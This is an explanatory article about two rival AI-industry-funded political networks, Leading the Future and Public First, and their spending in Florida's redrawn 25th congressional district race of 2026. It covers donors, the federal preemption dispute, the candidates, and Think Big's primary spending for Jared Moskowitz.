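# AI-funded super PACs in Florida's 25th congressional district race of 2026

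## The two AI political networks and how their money moves

On 3 November 2026, voters in Florida's 25th congressional district (FL-25) elected Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, to the US House of Representatives over Scott Singer, a Republican. Two rival networks with money from the artificial intelligence industry spent in the race. Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, backed Moskowitz. Defending Our Values PAC, part of the Public First network, backed Singer and attacked Dan Franzese, his opponent in the August Republican primary.

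The networks disagree about how strictly government should regulate AI, and especially about whether Congress should override state AI laws. Both operated nationwide in the 2026 midterms, and neither was formed specifically for Florida. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced $21.3 million of their money to Alex Bores's New York Democratic primary alone.

### Super PACs, independent expenditures and non-profits

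Federal law caps what any person may give to a candidate for Congress and bars corporations from giving to one directly. Looser rules apply to independent expenditures, which pay for messages such as television ads or mailers that urge a vote for or against a candidate and are made without coordinating with any campaign. Corporations and very rich people have been a growing source of election spending since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance law.

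Most of that money goes through super PACs (political action committees) or through non-profits that do not name their donors. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs to pay for independent expenditures (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Bellingcat). It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors by name to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports.

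A 501(c)(4), named after a provision of the tax code, is a non-profit "social welfare" organisation. It may engage in some politics and does not have to disclose its donors. It may also give to a super PAC, which then reports the non-profit's name while the non-profit's donors stay anonymous. Money that reaches an election this way is usually called "dark money". *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, a Washington Examiner article about the Public First network, describes this mechanism.

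The Internal Revenue Service does not allow a 501(c)(4) to make campaigning for or against candidates its "primary" activity. This is usually interpreted to mean that campaigning must account for less than half of the organisation's spending. The limit is relevant to the argument over Anthropic's donations, discussed below.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a stated budget of $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that the group would support friendly Democrats and Republicans and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, who worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt, who ran digital work for the Republican Mitt Romney's presidential campaign.

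Vlasto was also a strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which the founders of Leading the Future took as their model. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a senator sceptical of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate bid in California. The method is to raise a very large fund, spend it on allies in both parties and make an example of a few opponents. It works partly because politicians see the fund and adjust their positions before any money is spent on them.

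The network's main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Much smaller sums came from the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

Press accounts often shorten this to "OpenAI's super PAC", which is wrong on the public record. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity" and that OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI itself among the developers and individuals who together gave over $180 million to industry super PACs and dark-money groups, but the donors Koltai found in the FEC filings are the Brockmans and the a16z circle, with no gift from the company. Those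 filings would not show a gift from OpenAI to a non-profit that hides its donors, so they can't rule one out. Brockman's money is still relevant to OpenAI, because he has a large personal interest in how Congress treats the company he helps to run.

### Public First

The second network, Public First, followed in late November 2025. Two former House members, Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded it and set out to raise $50 million to counter Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC that funds other super PACs, whereas Public First's top organization is a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, which funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic races, Defending Our Values PAC for Republican ones, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

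By the end of June 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the non-profit's only publicly named donor. A handful of people gave directly to the super PACs, which must by law disclose their donors. These donors include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that the AI industry's political spending had prompted him to give and that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular".

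Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in May 2026. Unlike the company's donations, his gift could be spent for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

### The dispute over preemption

Both networks say they want a national AI law, but they disagree over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. California and several other states have passed AI laws or are considering them. In 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on new state AI regulation, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported. The Senate removed the moratorium after objections from both parties. Leading the Future launched that summer. Carson said the failed attempts at preemption had mobilised people behind Public First.

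Leading the Future argues that inconsistent state rules would burden AI developers and make the country less competitive. Vlasto and Moffatt said at the launch that their opponents wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". A developer releases one product to the whole country, so fifty sets of rules would multiply its legal work, and the strictest large state could end up setting the terms for everyone. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it the country's economic strength and security. The group's leaders do not describe themselves as opponents of all rules, and in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, they promised to support candidates who favour a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety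 of users, families, and communities".

Public First's founders emphasize AI's risks. Carson told CNBC that AI systems bring benefits and dangers, and that "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". Stewart wants to protect children and workers and keep advanced technology from China, and says that none of these goals is partisan. When Anthropic (2026) first gave to the group, it listed priorities that included a strong federal framework and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". It also listed openness about how developers manage risks, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks.

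So the two sides disagree largely about when a federal standard should replace state rules and how strong it should be. Anthropic said in its February statement that there was "no federal framework on the horizon". If that was right, a law that cancelled state rules first would leave developers with almost no AI-specific rules until Congress passed a standard. The case for keeping fifty separate regimes in the meantime would be much weaker if Congress could be relied on to pass a serious standard soon.

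People at Public First also suspect that Leading the Future opposes regulation itself and talks of a "federal standard" because it sounds better. The evidence is mixed. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, and found only one mention of regulation on its website outside the privacy policy, in a template letter to legislators with the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". But several of the group's ads call for a federal standard in place of state-by-state rules. Vlasto and Moffatt have said more about the goals of such a standard than about the duties it would place on developers, and the suspicion will be hard to dispel until they name some of those duties.

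### From donor to super PAC

Marc Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 22 August 2025, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a project that tracks political money. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave the same amount on 12 September, and Andreessen and Horowitz repeated their gifts on 11 February 2026, bringing the total to $75 million. Koltai, also working from FEC filings, puts the total from these donors and their firm at $125 million by early November. The last large gift the tracker lists is from February, so later contributions may explain the gap.

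Leading the Future runs few ads itself and passes on most of its money. It sent Think Big $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and another $10 million in the second, according to Axios and its later report *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. American Mission, the network's arm for Republican races, received the same amounts. By early November, each had received $20 million of the roughly $52 million Leading the Future had paid out. Andreessen's money could then go from Think Big's account to advertising for a Democrat such as Moskowitz. Because the donations are pooled in one account, nobody can trace a particular donor's money to a particular ad, but the filings list the donors.

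In a complaint to the FEC, which it describes in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, Campaign Legal Center says that Think Big and American Mission each reported paying nearly all their money to a single company, and that each company was formed shortly after the super PAC it serves. If the allegation is right, the filings show who the donors are but not who did the work the super PACs paid for. The network also includes Build American AI, a dark-money group that does not have to name its donors. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, its purpose is to run issue ads about legislation, while the super PACs handle elections.

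The other network's money is harder to trace from the start because Anthropic is the only donor to Public First Action whose name is public. Public First Action gives money to Defending Our Values, whose FEC report shows a contribution from Public First Action. Koltai counted $7.9 million transferred this way by early November 2026, along with $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $1 million to Public First PAC, for a total of $24.3 million. Defending Our Values could spend its share on advertising for Singer or against Franzese.

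Some of the donors to that account are named. A few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe gave directly to Defending Our Values, in amounts from $1,000 to $100,000. Public First PAC added $300,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei gave his $1 million to Public First PAC in May, after that transfer, and Koltai's November figures include no further money from that committee to Defending Our Values. On the disclosed record, his gift did not pass through Public First PAC to Defending Our Values, the group that spent in FL-25.

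The rest is anonymous. Public First Action declined to tell Transformer who its donors were, as a matter of general policy. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and observed that Leading the Future names the donors behind its election spending. Cohen called the use of a non-profit "pretty standard". A group can want openness about dangerous technology without wanting it about campaign money, since the two serve different purposes. But a voter in FL-25 could look up who funded Think Big, and not who supplied most of the money behind Defending Our Values.

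### Anthropic's $40 million and its condition

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The first gift could not be used for campaign ads, although newspapers assumed it would be when Anthropic announced it. The restriction became public in the spring, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. (The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.) "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", a spokesperson replied, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither the company nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction before. Transformer thought the silence had helped the group by making it seem to have more money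 for campaigns than it did.

In its own, broader statement of July 2026, Anthropic said that both donations were only for educating the public and working on policy, and that the group could not spend them to help or hurt candidates at any level of government.

The objection is that money is interchangeable. Suppose Public First Action plans to spend $10 million on education and $10 million on elections, and its other donors have given $10 million without conditions. That sum alone would have to cover both purposes. If Anthropic adds $10 million for education only, the group can send all of the other donors' money to the super PACs. Anthropic's gift then allows more spending on ads, even though none of its money pays for them.

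If tax rules require a 501(c)(4) to keep political spending below half of its total, each dollar it spends on education lets it spend almost a dollar on electioneering. To pass $24.3 million to super PACs, Public First Action would need to spend at least as much on other things, and Anthropic's $40 million would cover that other spending by itself.

Before Anthropic gave anything, transparency advocates were worried about a cruder version, in which contractors would use non-profits of this kind to get round the ban, according to the Washington Examiner. Craig Holman of the watchdog Public Citizen said that a contractor who earmarked a gift for a super PAC would be breaking the law, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Carson's group would not rule out Anthropic's money when the newspaper asked, and Carson said his donors were a diverse coalition from inside and outside the industry.

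Anthropic replies by pointing to the condition on its donation, which is the opposite of the earmark that Holman described. The sums make it believable that the condition was kept. At the end of June, when Public First Action claimed more than $80 million, Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. Even after subtracting what donors gave directly to the super PACs, that leaves well over $50 million from others, more than twice what the non-profit had passed to super PACs by November. It could have made those transfers without Anthropic's money. The interchangeability argument also assumes that the group would otherwise have spent unrestricted money on education, which donors who gave in order to fight Leading the Future might not have allowed. Transformer, unlike the critics, wrote that the network might be a "paper tiger" because Anthropic's millions were off limits.

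None of this fully answers the objection, because Anthropic's statement covers only how its own money is used, not the other money it frees up. The $40 million for one half of the organisation's work probably made the other half somewhat easier to fund. Outsiders can't calculate by how much, because Public First Action does not have to publish what it spends on each. For FL-25, it is accurate to say that Anthropic funded the parent of Defending Our Values on terms that forbade using the money for elections.

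### One arm for each party

Each network keeps separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican races. According to The Intercept (2026), AI and cryptocurrency groups do this because it obscures where the money comes from and attracts donors who want to help only one party. As the ads show, the separation also lets a committee use one party's language in that party's primaries without having to answer for what its sister committee says elsewhere.

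Koltai's study of more than 300 online video ad campaigns includes ads from both networks for candidates of both parties. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. American Mission told voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both. Also in Texas, the Public First network ran ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz through Defending Our Values and for the Democrat Colin Allred through Jobs and Democracy.

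None of those four ads mentions AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads "often do not mention AI at all". The Texas Tribune (2026) also noted the groups' generic names and their ads' omission of AI. A newspaper report carried by ArcaMax quotes one such ad, for the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". Koltai discusses the omission alongside polls showing that distrust of AI crosses party lines. An ad praising a candidate's views on AI regulation would also invite viewers to ask who had paid for it.

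The two non-profits have been more willing to mention AI in their ads. Build American AI's ads attack state-by-state AI rules. Public First Action ran an ad telling New Jersey voters to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". That ad does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, because it never tells anyone how to vote.

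## The redrawn district, the candidates and Florida's argument over AI law

Both networks existed before FL-25 took its present form. After President Donald Trump demanded that states redraw their congressional maps to elect more Republicans, Governor Ron DeSantis drew a new one for Florida. The Republican-controlled legislature passed it on 29 April 2026 and DeSantis signed it on 4 May, as Man reported in *Moskowitz signals plan to run for reelection*. The new map increases the number of Republican-leaning districts from 20 to 24 and reduces the number of Democratic-leaning ones from eight to four.

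In 2010, Florida's voters amended the state constitution to ban partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party. Opponents of the new map sued almost immediately. DeSantis's team argued that the amendment would not survive *Callais*, a redistricting case then before the US Supreme Court. A state court upheld the map on 27 May, less than three months before the 18 August primaries.

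### How the map made FL-25

South Florida used to have five Democratic-leaning seats. The new map packs the region's Democrats into three, and Inside Elections' *Florida House* describes FL-25 as a district with "no true predecessor", assembled from the pieces left over. About 46% of its people come from the old 23rd district, which Moskowitz represented, 30% from the old 24th and only 16% from the old 25th. The new district is a long, thin strip of coast that runs from Delray Beach through Boca Raton to Miami Beach and covers parts of three counties. It is the least compact district in the state by the formulas courts use to measure a district's shape.

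The old 25th reached inland to suburbs such as Weston and Pembroke Pines. Without them the district is whiter (54% of residents, up from 31%) and has more college graduates (49%, up from 42%). It also has many more Republicans, because the beach towns vote Republican. Inside Elections' average of the parties' margins in past elections in the 25th went from a Democratic lead of 15 points to an even split.

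Trump beat Kamala Harris within the new lines by 54.2% to 45.0% in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Moskowitz, Singer compete in Florida's redrawn 25th Congressional District* (2026). Joe Biden had carried the same area against Trump by 52% to 47% in 2020. (Inside Elections has Biden ahead by 9 points and Trump by 5, and seems to have swapped the two margins.) The margin swung about 14 points in four years, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to 2026. Kyle Kondik, who edits the forecasting newsletter Sabato's Crystal Ball, told Man that Trump's nine-point margin "very likely overstates how Republican it will be in 2026". Matthew Isbell, a Democratic data analyst, called FL-25 "almost surely the most heavily Jewish district in the state" and thought Moskowitz could win back many of the Jewish voters who had moved right in 2024.

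Baltodano reported in the Miami Herald that 32.9% of registered voters are Republicans, 31.2% are Democrats and 35.9% belong to neither party. The Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball all rated the race a Toss-up.

### How the candidates came to run there

Moskowitz's home in Parkland fell into a Republican-leaning district that stretches west to the Gulf of Mexico. The new 23rd kept the number of his old seat and is safely Democratic, but four-fifths of its residents had been constituents of Lois Frankel, another Democrat, and she chose to run there. ArcaMax reported that Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who held the old 25th, moved to the safe 20th. That left Moskowitz with the new 25th, on the coast. His spokesman said in early May that he would run "where the majority of his constituents reside". The share was slightly less than a majority. His old seat supplied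 46% of FL-25's residents, and because districts have equal populations, that is also roughly 46% of the old seat's residents, more than any other new district took.

He also promised to return to his old district if the courts threw out the map. The Washington Examiner's *Jared Moskowitz launches bid in competitive Florida district* (2026) dates his formal announcement to 28 May, one day after the state court's ruling. The move made his re-election harder, since Cook had rated the old 23rd Lean Democratic in March, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida's 23rd Congressional District election, 2026*.

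His Republican challengers moved faster. Singer, who had entered the race for the old 23rd in December 2025, switched to FL-25 on 30 April, before DeSantis signed the map. He told reporters he was running where "I was born, raised, and live today" (Bakich 2026, *Scott Singer Announces 25th Congressional District Run*). George Moraitis and Joe Kaufman, the party's 2024 nominee in the old 23rd, also switched from that district to FL-25.

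Franzese came from the north, where he had been the Republican nominee in the old 22nd district in 2024. Most of that district's voters were now in the new 23rd, which no Republican was likely to win. The Dan Franzese campaign's *DAN FRANZESE ANNOUNCES CANDIDACY FOR U.S. CONGRESS IN FLORIDA'S 25TH DISTRICT* justifies the move by saying that FL-25 overlaps the old 22nd. But three other districts supplied 92% of FL-25's people, so at most 8% came from the 22nd.

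### The candidates

Jared Moskowitz served on Parkland's city commission and then in the Florida House, where he helped pass gun legislation after the mass shooting at the town's high school. DeSantis made him the state's emergency management director in 2019, which put him in charge of parts of the pandemic response, and later appointed him to the Broward County Commission. He won his seat in Congress in 2022. He is a centrist and a strong supporter of Israel. He opened his 2026 campaign by focusing on the cost of living, antisemitism and political extremism.

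Oliver Larkin, Moskowitz's opponent in the Democratic primary, is a union organiser from Fort Lauderdale who volunteered for Bernie Sanders in 2016. The Democratic Socialists of America endorsed him. Bustos and Gillespie (2026), in *Democrat Oliver Larkin blasts Rep. Jared Moskowitz as 'DeSantis Democrat'*, list his positions, including Medicare for All, a $25 minimum wage and abolishing the immigration agency ICE. AI is not on the list. He refuses money from corporate PACs and criticised Moskowitz for taking a cheque from what he called "Elon Musk's corporate PAC".

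Scott Singer, a business attorney, was mayor of Boca Raton from 2018 to 2026. He is a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and chairs its council of mayors. He once had friends in both parties, and two Democratic members of Congress endorsed him for mayor in 2018. That history became a problem in the Republican primary. Manjarres (2026) observed in *Scott Singer Denies Endorsing a Democrat Over a Republican* that Singer and Moraitis, a former state representative from Fort Lauderdale, each needed to look like the more conservative candidate.

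Dan Franzese is a businessman with an MBA from Wharton who presents himself as a political outsider. Trump endorsed him in 2024, when he lost in the old 22nd district.

These campaigns all had much less money than the AI networks. On 31 March Moskowitz and Singer each had $1.2 million in the bank, though $424,000 of Singer's was money he had lent his campaign. Moraitis had about $484,000. By late July Moskowitz had raised $3 million in total and Singer $2 million, and Leading the Future or Public First could match either amount with a fraction of its available funds.

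### What the candidates had said and done about AI

Moskowitz has the longest record on AI because he was in Congress while it dealt with the issue, and his record is clearest on China. He joined a bipartisan bill to ban the Chinese AI system DeepSeek from federal devices. He said of the Chinese Communist Party, "We can't risk it gaining a foothold through DeepSeek", in his office's *Moskowitz Joins Bill to Safeguard American Data and Privacy*.

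Moskowitz is also a senior member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. The bill would require a Commerce Department licence to export certain AI chips, let Congress block sales to adversaries, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for two years. Roll Call (2026) reported that the Trump White House opposed it. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) names the two members who voted no and the one who voted "present", all Republicans. Moskowitz is not among them, so he either voted for the bill or missed the vote. A yes vote would have matched the position of Public First, which favours chip export controls, but nearly everyone else on the committee also voted yes.

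Moskowitz has little record on preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a huge tax bill, which no House Democrat supported, according to Florida Politics. He therefore did not vote for the moratorium, but Democrats had many other reasons to oppose the bill.

A letter from November 2025 is a better test because it dealt only with federal efforts to block state AI laws. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published it with the signatures of about 80 House Democrats, who opposed "any effort" to revive the moratorium in that year's defence bill. They also objected to a reported plan for an executive order by Trump, under which the Justice Department would challenge state AI laws in court and agencies would withhold broadband money from states that kept them. Moskowitz did not sign. This is weak evidence of what he thought, since members skip such letters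 for all sorts of reasons and only one of Florida's eight House Democrats, Darren Soto, signed. Leading the Future could still have found it encouraging.

Signing the letter would not have shown where Moskowitz stood on federal preemption, because a Democrat could oppose a blanket moratorium and still support narrower limits on state AI laws. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, signed it, and in June 2026 she and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill to stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the draft would bar states from requiring tests before a model's release but let them regulate how people use AI. Moskowitz's votes, bills and letters do not show whether he supported such limits, and none of them deals with child safety or data centres.

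Singer had no public record on AI. BallotReady, a voter-information site, lists his positions on cryptocurrency (he favours it), China, energy, Israel and the border. The three numbered points in a 15 July memo on what voters needed to know about him (Scott Singer for Congress, 2026) are about government waste and congressional ethics, lower taxes, and deportations. As mayor he had no vote on federal technology policy. The closest he came to discussing AI was a promise to cut "overregulation" and write the gains from Trump's executive orders into law. Read literally, that promise is closer to Leading the Future's programme than to Public First's, but Public First's network backed him. A general promise to cut regulation doesn't commit a candidate to anything on AI, and plenty of Republicans who dislike business regulation make an exception where technology companies and children are concerned.

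In his announcement, Franzese promised to support Trump's agenda, make life cheaper and hold career politicians to account. He did not mention AI. A Republican primary voter could not have learned from his announcement or Singer's platform that the two men differed on AI.

The known records do not explain why each network chose its candidate, but the seat's importance to control of the House explains more. Republicans held the House by 219 to 212, with four vacancies, and FL-25 was one of the few districts that either party could win. Citing a person familiar with the group's plans, Fox News' *Two House races take center stage* (2026) reported that Defending Our Values saw Singer's race as a chance to preserve the Republican majority. The networks may also have known things that voters did not, because candidates answer interest groups' questions in private. One Florida Republican is known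 to have discussed AI regulation that way in 2026.

### Florida's dispute with Washington

That Republican was Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor. His race mattered to the AI groups because Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, disagreed with the White House over AI law. Trump wants a light national standard. DeSantis wanted states to write their own rules and backed an "AI Bill of Rights", an unusual position for a Republican, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). The measure failed in the Republican-controlled legislature in 2026.

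Florida has legislated on narrower AI issues. A 2024 law requires a disclaimer on political ads that use AI to depict candidates deceptively or mislead voters about ballot questions. A 2026 measure aims to keep residents from paying higher utility bills because of data centres, which use large amounts of electricity to run AI systems, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026).

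Democrats also proposed AI laws. Christine Hunschofsky, a state representative from Moskowitz's home town, introduced a bill in December 2025 to hold companies accountable for marketing AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or partners) to children. Bustos (2025), in *Florida legislator proposes bill to place 'common-sense guardrails' for AI chatbots*, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which more than 70% of teenagers had used such companions and half used them regularly.

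The kind of preemption in a federal law would determine how much of this it cancelled. A full moratorium on state AI rules would have threatened a chatbot law like Hunschofsky's. The Trahan–Obernolte draft would probably have spared it, since the draft let states regulate how AI is used, and a law about electricity bills looks safer still. But the draft would have stopped Florida from requiring safety tests before a company released a model. The Senate had rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, so outright bans on state action had little open support in Congress, and the practical argument had moved to how to divide powers between the federal government and the states.

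DeSantis could not run again because of term limits. His successor would decide whether to revive his AI bill or side with Trump.

### Two networks behind one candidate for governor

Both networks backed Donalds, a congressman from south-west Florida. He had Trump's endorsement and a large lead in the polls, so both were seeking favour with the likely winner.

Leading the Future said in February that it would spend $5 million to support Donalds. On 4 March it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state political committee founded the month before. Like a super PAC, such a committee can take unlimited sums and spend them on ads. WUSF's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026) reported that the committee put $2 million into pro-Donalds advertising that month. Its chairman was Bill Furst, Sarasota County's property appraiser, whose financial disclosures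 showed no close ties to the AI industry. Its registered address was a Staples shop in Tallahassee. The non-profit newsroom Suncoast Searchlight first published the story. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told the newsroom that committees often pass money among themselves to hide which donors are helping which candidates. In this case the money was easy to trace, because Leading the Future was the committee's only donor. The group did not tell reporters what had happened to the rest of the $5 million.

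In mid-July, Public First Action launched a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that the first ads, worth at least $7 million, featured Donalds and three US senators. Fox News named Singer as one of the first two House candidates to benefit from what appears to be the same $15 million, which it described as an election effort by Defending Our Values.

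By 17 August, the day before the primary, each network had spent more than $2 million on ads for Donalds, according to the tracking firm AdImpact. The networks were among the race's biggest spenders and outspent his Republican opponents. Leading the Future's ads avoided the subject of AI and focused on Trump's endorsement, while Public First Action's ads praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI.

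Both groups could claim Donalds because he had taken positions that appealed to each. According to Insurance Journal, he had endorsed a light federal standard, Leading the Future's main aim, in private conversations and questionnaires. He had also supported, in public and in private, DeSantis's view that states must step in to protect children. He signed a pledge from Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, that calls for strict guardrails and parental oversight of AI in schools. These positions are compatible if the federal standard leaves child safety to the states, and Donalds did not have to say what he would do if it didn't.

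Data centres were a harder issue for him. He had said that "Florida should lead" on AI, and rivals accused him of being too friendly to facilities that use a lot of water and electricity. He answered with an ad promising that developers who failed to protect residents and their bills "won't build data centers, period". PolitiFact reported that Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor and one of his opponents, attacked him over the pro-AI super PAC's money. The spending had become an issue in the primary, which may help explain why Leading the Future kept AI out of its ads.

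Donalds won the nomination on 18 August. The AI money probably did not decide the result. His campaign had raised $22 million by the end of March, more than all his Republican rivals combined, and Trump had endorsed him before either network spent anything. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, thought the networks were spending to gain access to the next governor. She said they might disagree about policy, but "they agree money gets you in the room". Donalds's spokesman replied that the candidate "answers to no one but the people of Florida".

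The networks also supported the same candidates in a few smaller races in Oklahoma and New Jersey, but not in FL-25. There, Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, who first had to defeat Larkin, while Public First's Republican arm tried to decide which Republican would face him in November.

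## Think Big's spending for Jared Moskowitz in the Democratic primary

Oliver Larkin ran well to Moskowitz's left on health care, immigration and especially Israel. He calls himself an anti-Zionist and opposes sending Israel weapons. Moskowitz strongly supports Israel and has raised a lot of money from donors associated with the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group. Susan MacManus, a political scientist at the University of South Florida, told The Intercept that she expected the race to be the state's "biggest test" of the generational and ideological divide among Democrats (*A Democratic Socialist Aims to Oust a Top AIPAC Beneficiary in Florida*, 2026).

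The two men also disagreed about how a Democrat could hold a district that Trump had carried by nine points. On his website, Moskowitz stressed his bipartisan record, including his job under DeSantis. Larkin thought Florida Democrats had lost because they moved right. He believed an openly left-wing candidate could excite the party's base and win independents, who "see the status quo politics as completely broken".

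AI policy played little visible part in the primary. Late in the contest, Think Big, the AI-funded arm of Leading the Future for Democratic races, spent about $310,000 supporting Moskowitz.

### What Think Big paid for

Think Big had spent $309,574 on independent expenditures for Moskowitz as of 1 December, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which compiles the committee's FEC reports. The committee spent nothing against Larkin. Colton (2026), in *Super PACs Pour Money Into Frankel, Moskowitz Re-Election Campaigns*, reported on 11 August that it had already spent more than $300,000 on digital ads, ad production and text messages. At most about $9,600 was spent after that report, so almost all of the spending took place during the primary.

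Most of Think Big's spending probably reached voters in August. Super PACs have to report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election, so a first report usually appears soon after the ads do. An early version of the FL-25 page in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows only one AI super PAC in the race, Defending Our Values, with $1.48 million in spending. Defending Our Values PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that its total had passed $1.5 million by 5 August, so the tracker page must be slightly older. Think Big's first report therefore probably came between the start of August and Colton's article on the 11th, though it could have come a few days earlier if the tracker was slow to update.

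Colton does not name the companies that Think Big paid. In other races it paid Lantern Production Consultants LLC of Sparks, Nevada. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from July lists $12,000 to Lantern for media production and $5,223 for placement fees, in support of Marilyn Strickland in Washington state. In August Think Big reported another $315,803 to Lantern for mail and television supporting Daniel Koh in Massachusetts. Lantern may have handled the Florida work too. But if the FEC complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026) is right, a payee's name in Think Big's filings would not show who made the ads and sent the texts.

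It is also unclear what those ads and texts said, since neither Colton nor The Intercept describes them or reports whether they mentioned AI. Koltai found that the network's video ads in other races often left AI out. These probably did too, but that is a guess based on the other races. Texts and targeted digital ads are harder for the public to track than television ads because only the people on the sender's list see them.

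The Intercept credits the $300,000 to Leading the Future, and Insurance Journal also names that parent group as Moskowitz's supporter, but Think Big bought the ads. Leading the Future had supplied $24.5 million of the $25 million that Think Big had raised by mid-October, but had reported no independent expenditures of its own as of 4 June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Treating the two groups as separate donors would count the same $300,000 twice. Colton's description of Think Big as "linked to OpenAI and Palantir" is also imprecise, because the links are through individual donors.

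### How much it was

Moskowitz's own campaign was well funded. Jared Moskowitz for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows just over $3 million in receipts for the election cycle up to 29 July and $1.9 million in the bank. The table compares Think Big's spending with the other main sums in the primary.

| Source | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moskowitz's campaign | $3,010,563 | All receipts for the cycle, to 29 July |
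| Donors associated with AIPAC | $953,000 | Gifts to Moskowitz's campaign, on OpenSecrets' count |
| Think Big | $309,574 | Independent expenditures for Moskowitz |
| New Democrat Majority | $250,000 | Ads for Moskowitz, from Colton's report of 11 August |
| Larkin's campaign | Over $1 million | Total raised, on the campaign's own count of 13 August |

Think Big's spending was about a tenth of Moskowitz's total, but it was larger relative to what his campaign was spending at the time. The campaign spent $347,147 on everything, including staff and advertising, from 1 to 29 July. Think Big then spent nearly as much, probably within a couple of weeks.

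At the end of July, Moskowitz had enough cash to buy the same advertising six times over. But paying for it himself would have left him less for the autumn, when he expected to face a well-funded Republican in a toss-up district. Think Big's spending was therefore useful to him even if he would have won the primary without it. Larkin had raised about a third as much as Moskowitz and had no comparable reserve.

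Colton found one other large outside spender, New Democrat Majority, a PAC linked to the centrist, pro-business New Democrat Coalition in Congress. Together, it and Think Big spent about $560,000, more than half of what Larkin's campaign had raised. Lois Frankel also had a progressive challenger in the neighboring 23rd district, where Protect Progress, an affiliate of the crypto industry's Fairshake, spent more than $50,000 on mailers.

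Think Big spent $18.79 million nationwide, less than 2% of it to support Moskowitz. Its spending for him ranked twelfth among the 16 Democrats it supported. It spent about 26 times as much, $8.16 million, against Alex Bores in New York, the only candidate it opposed.

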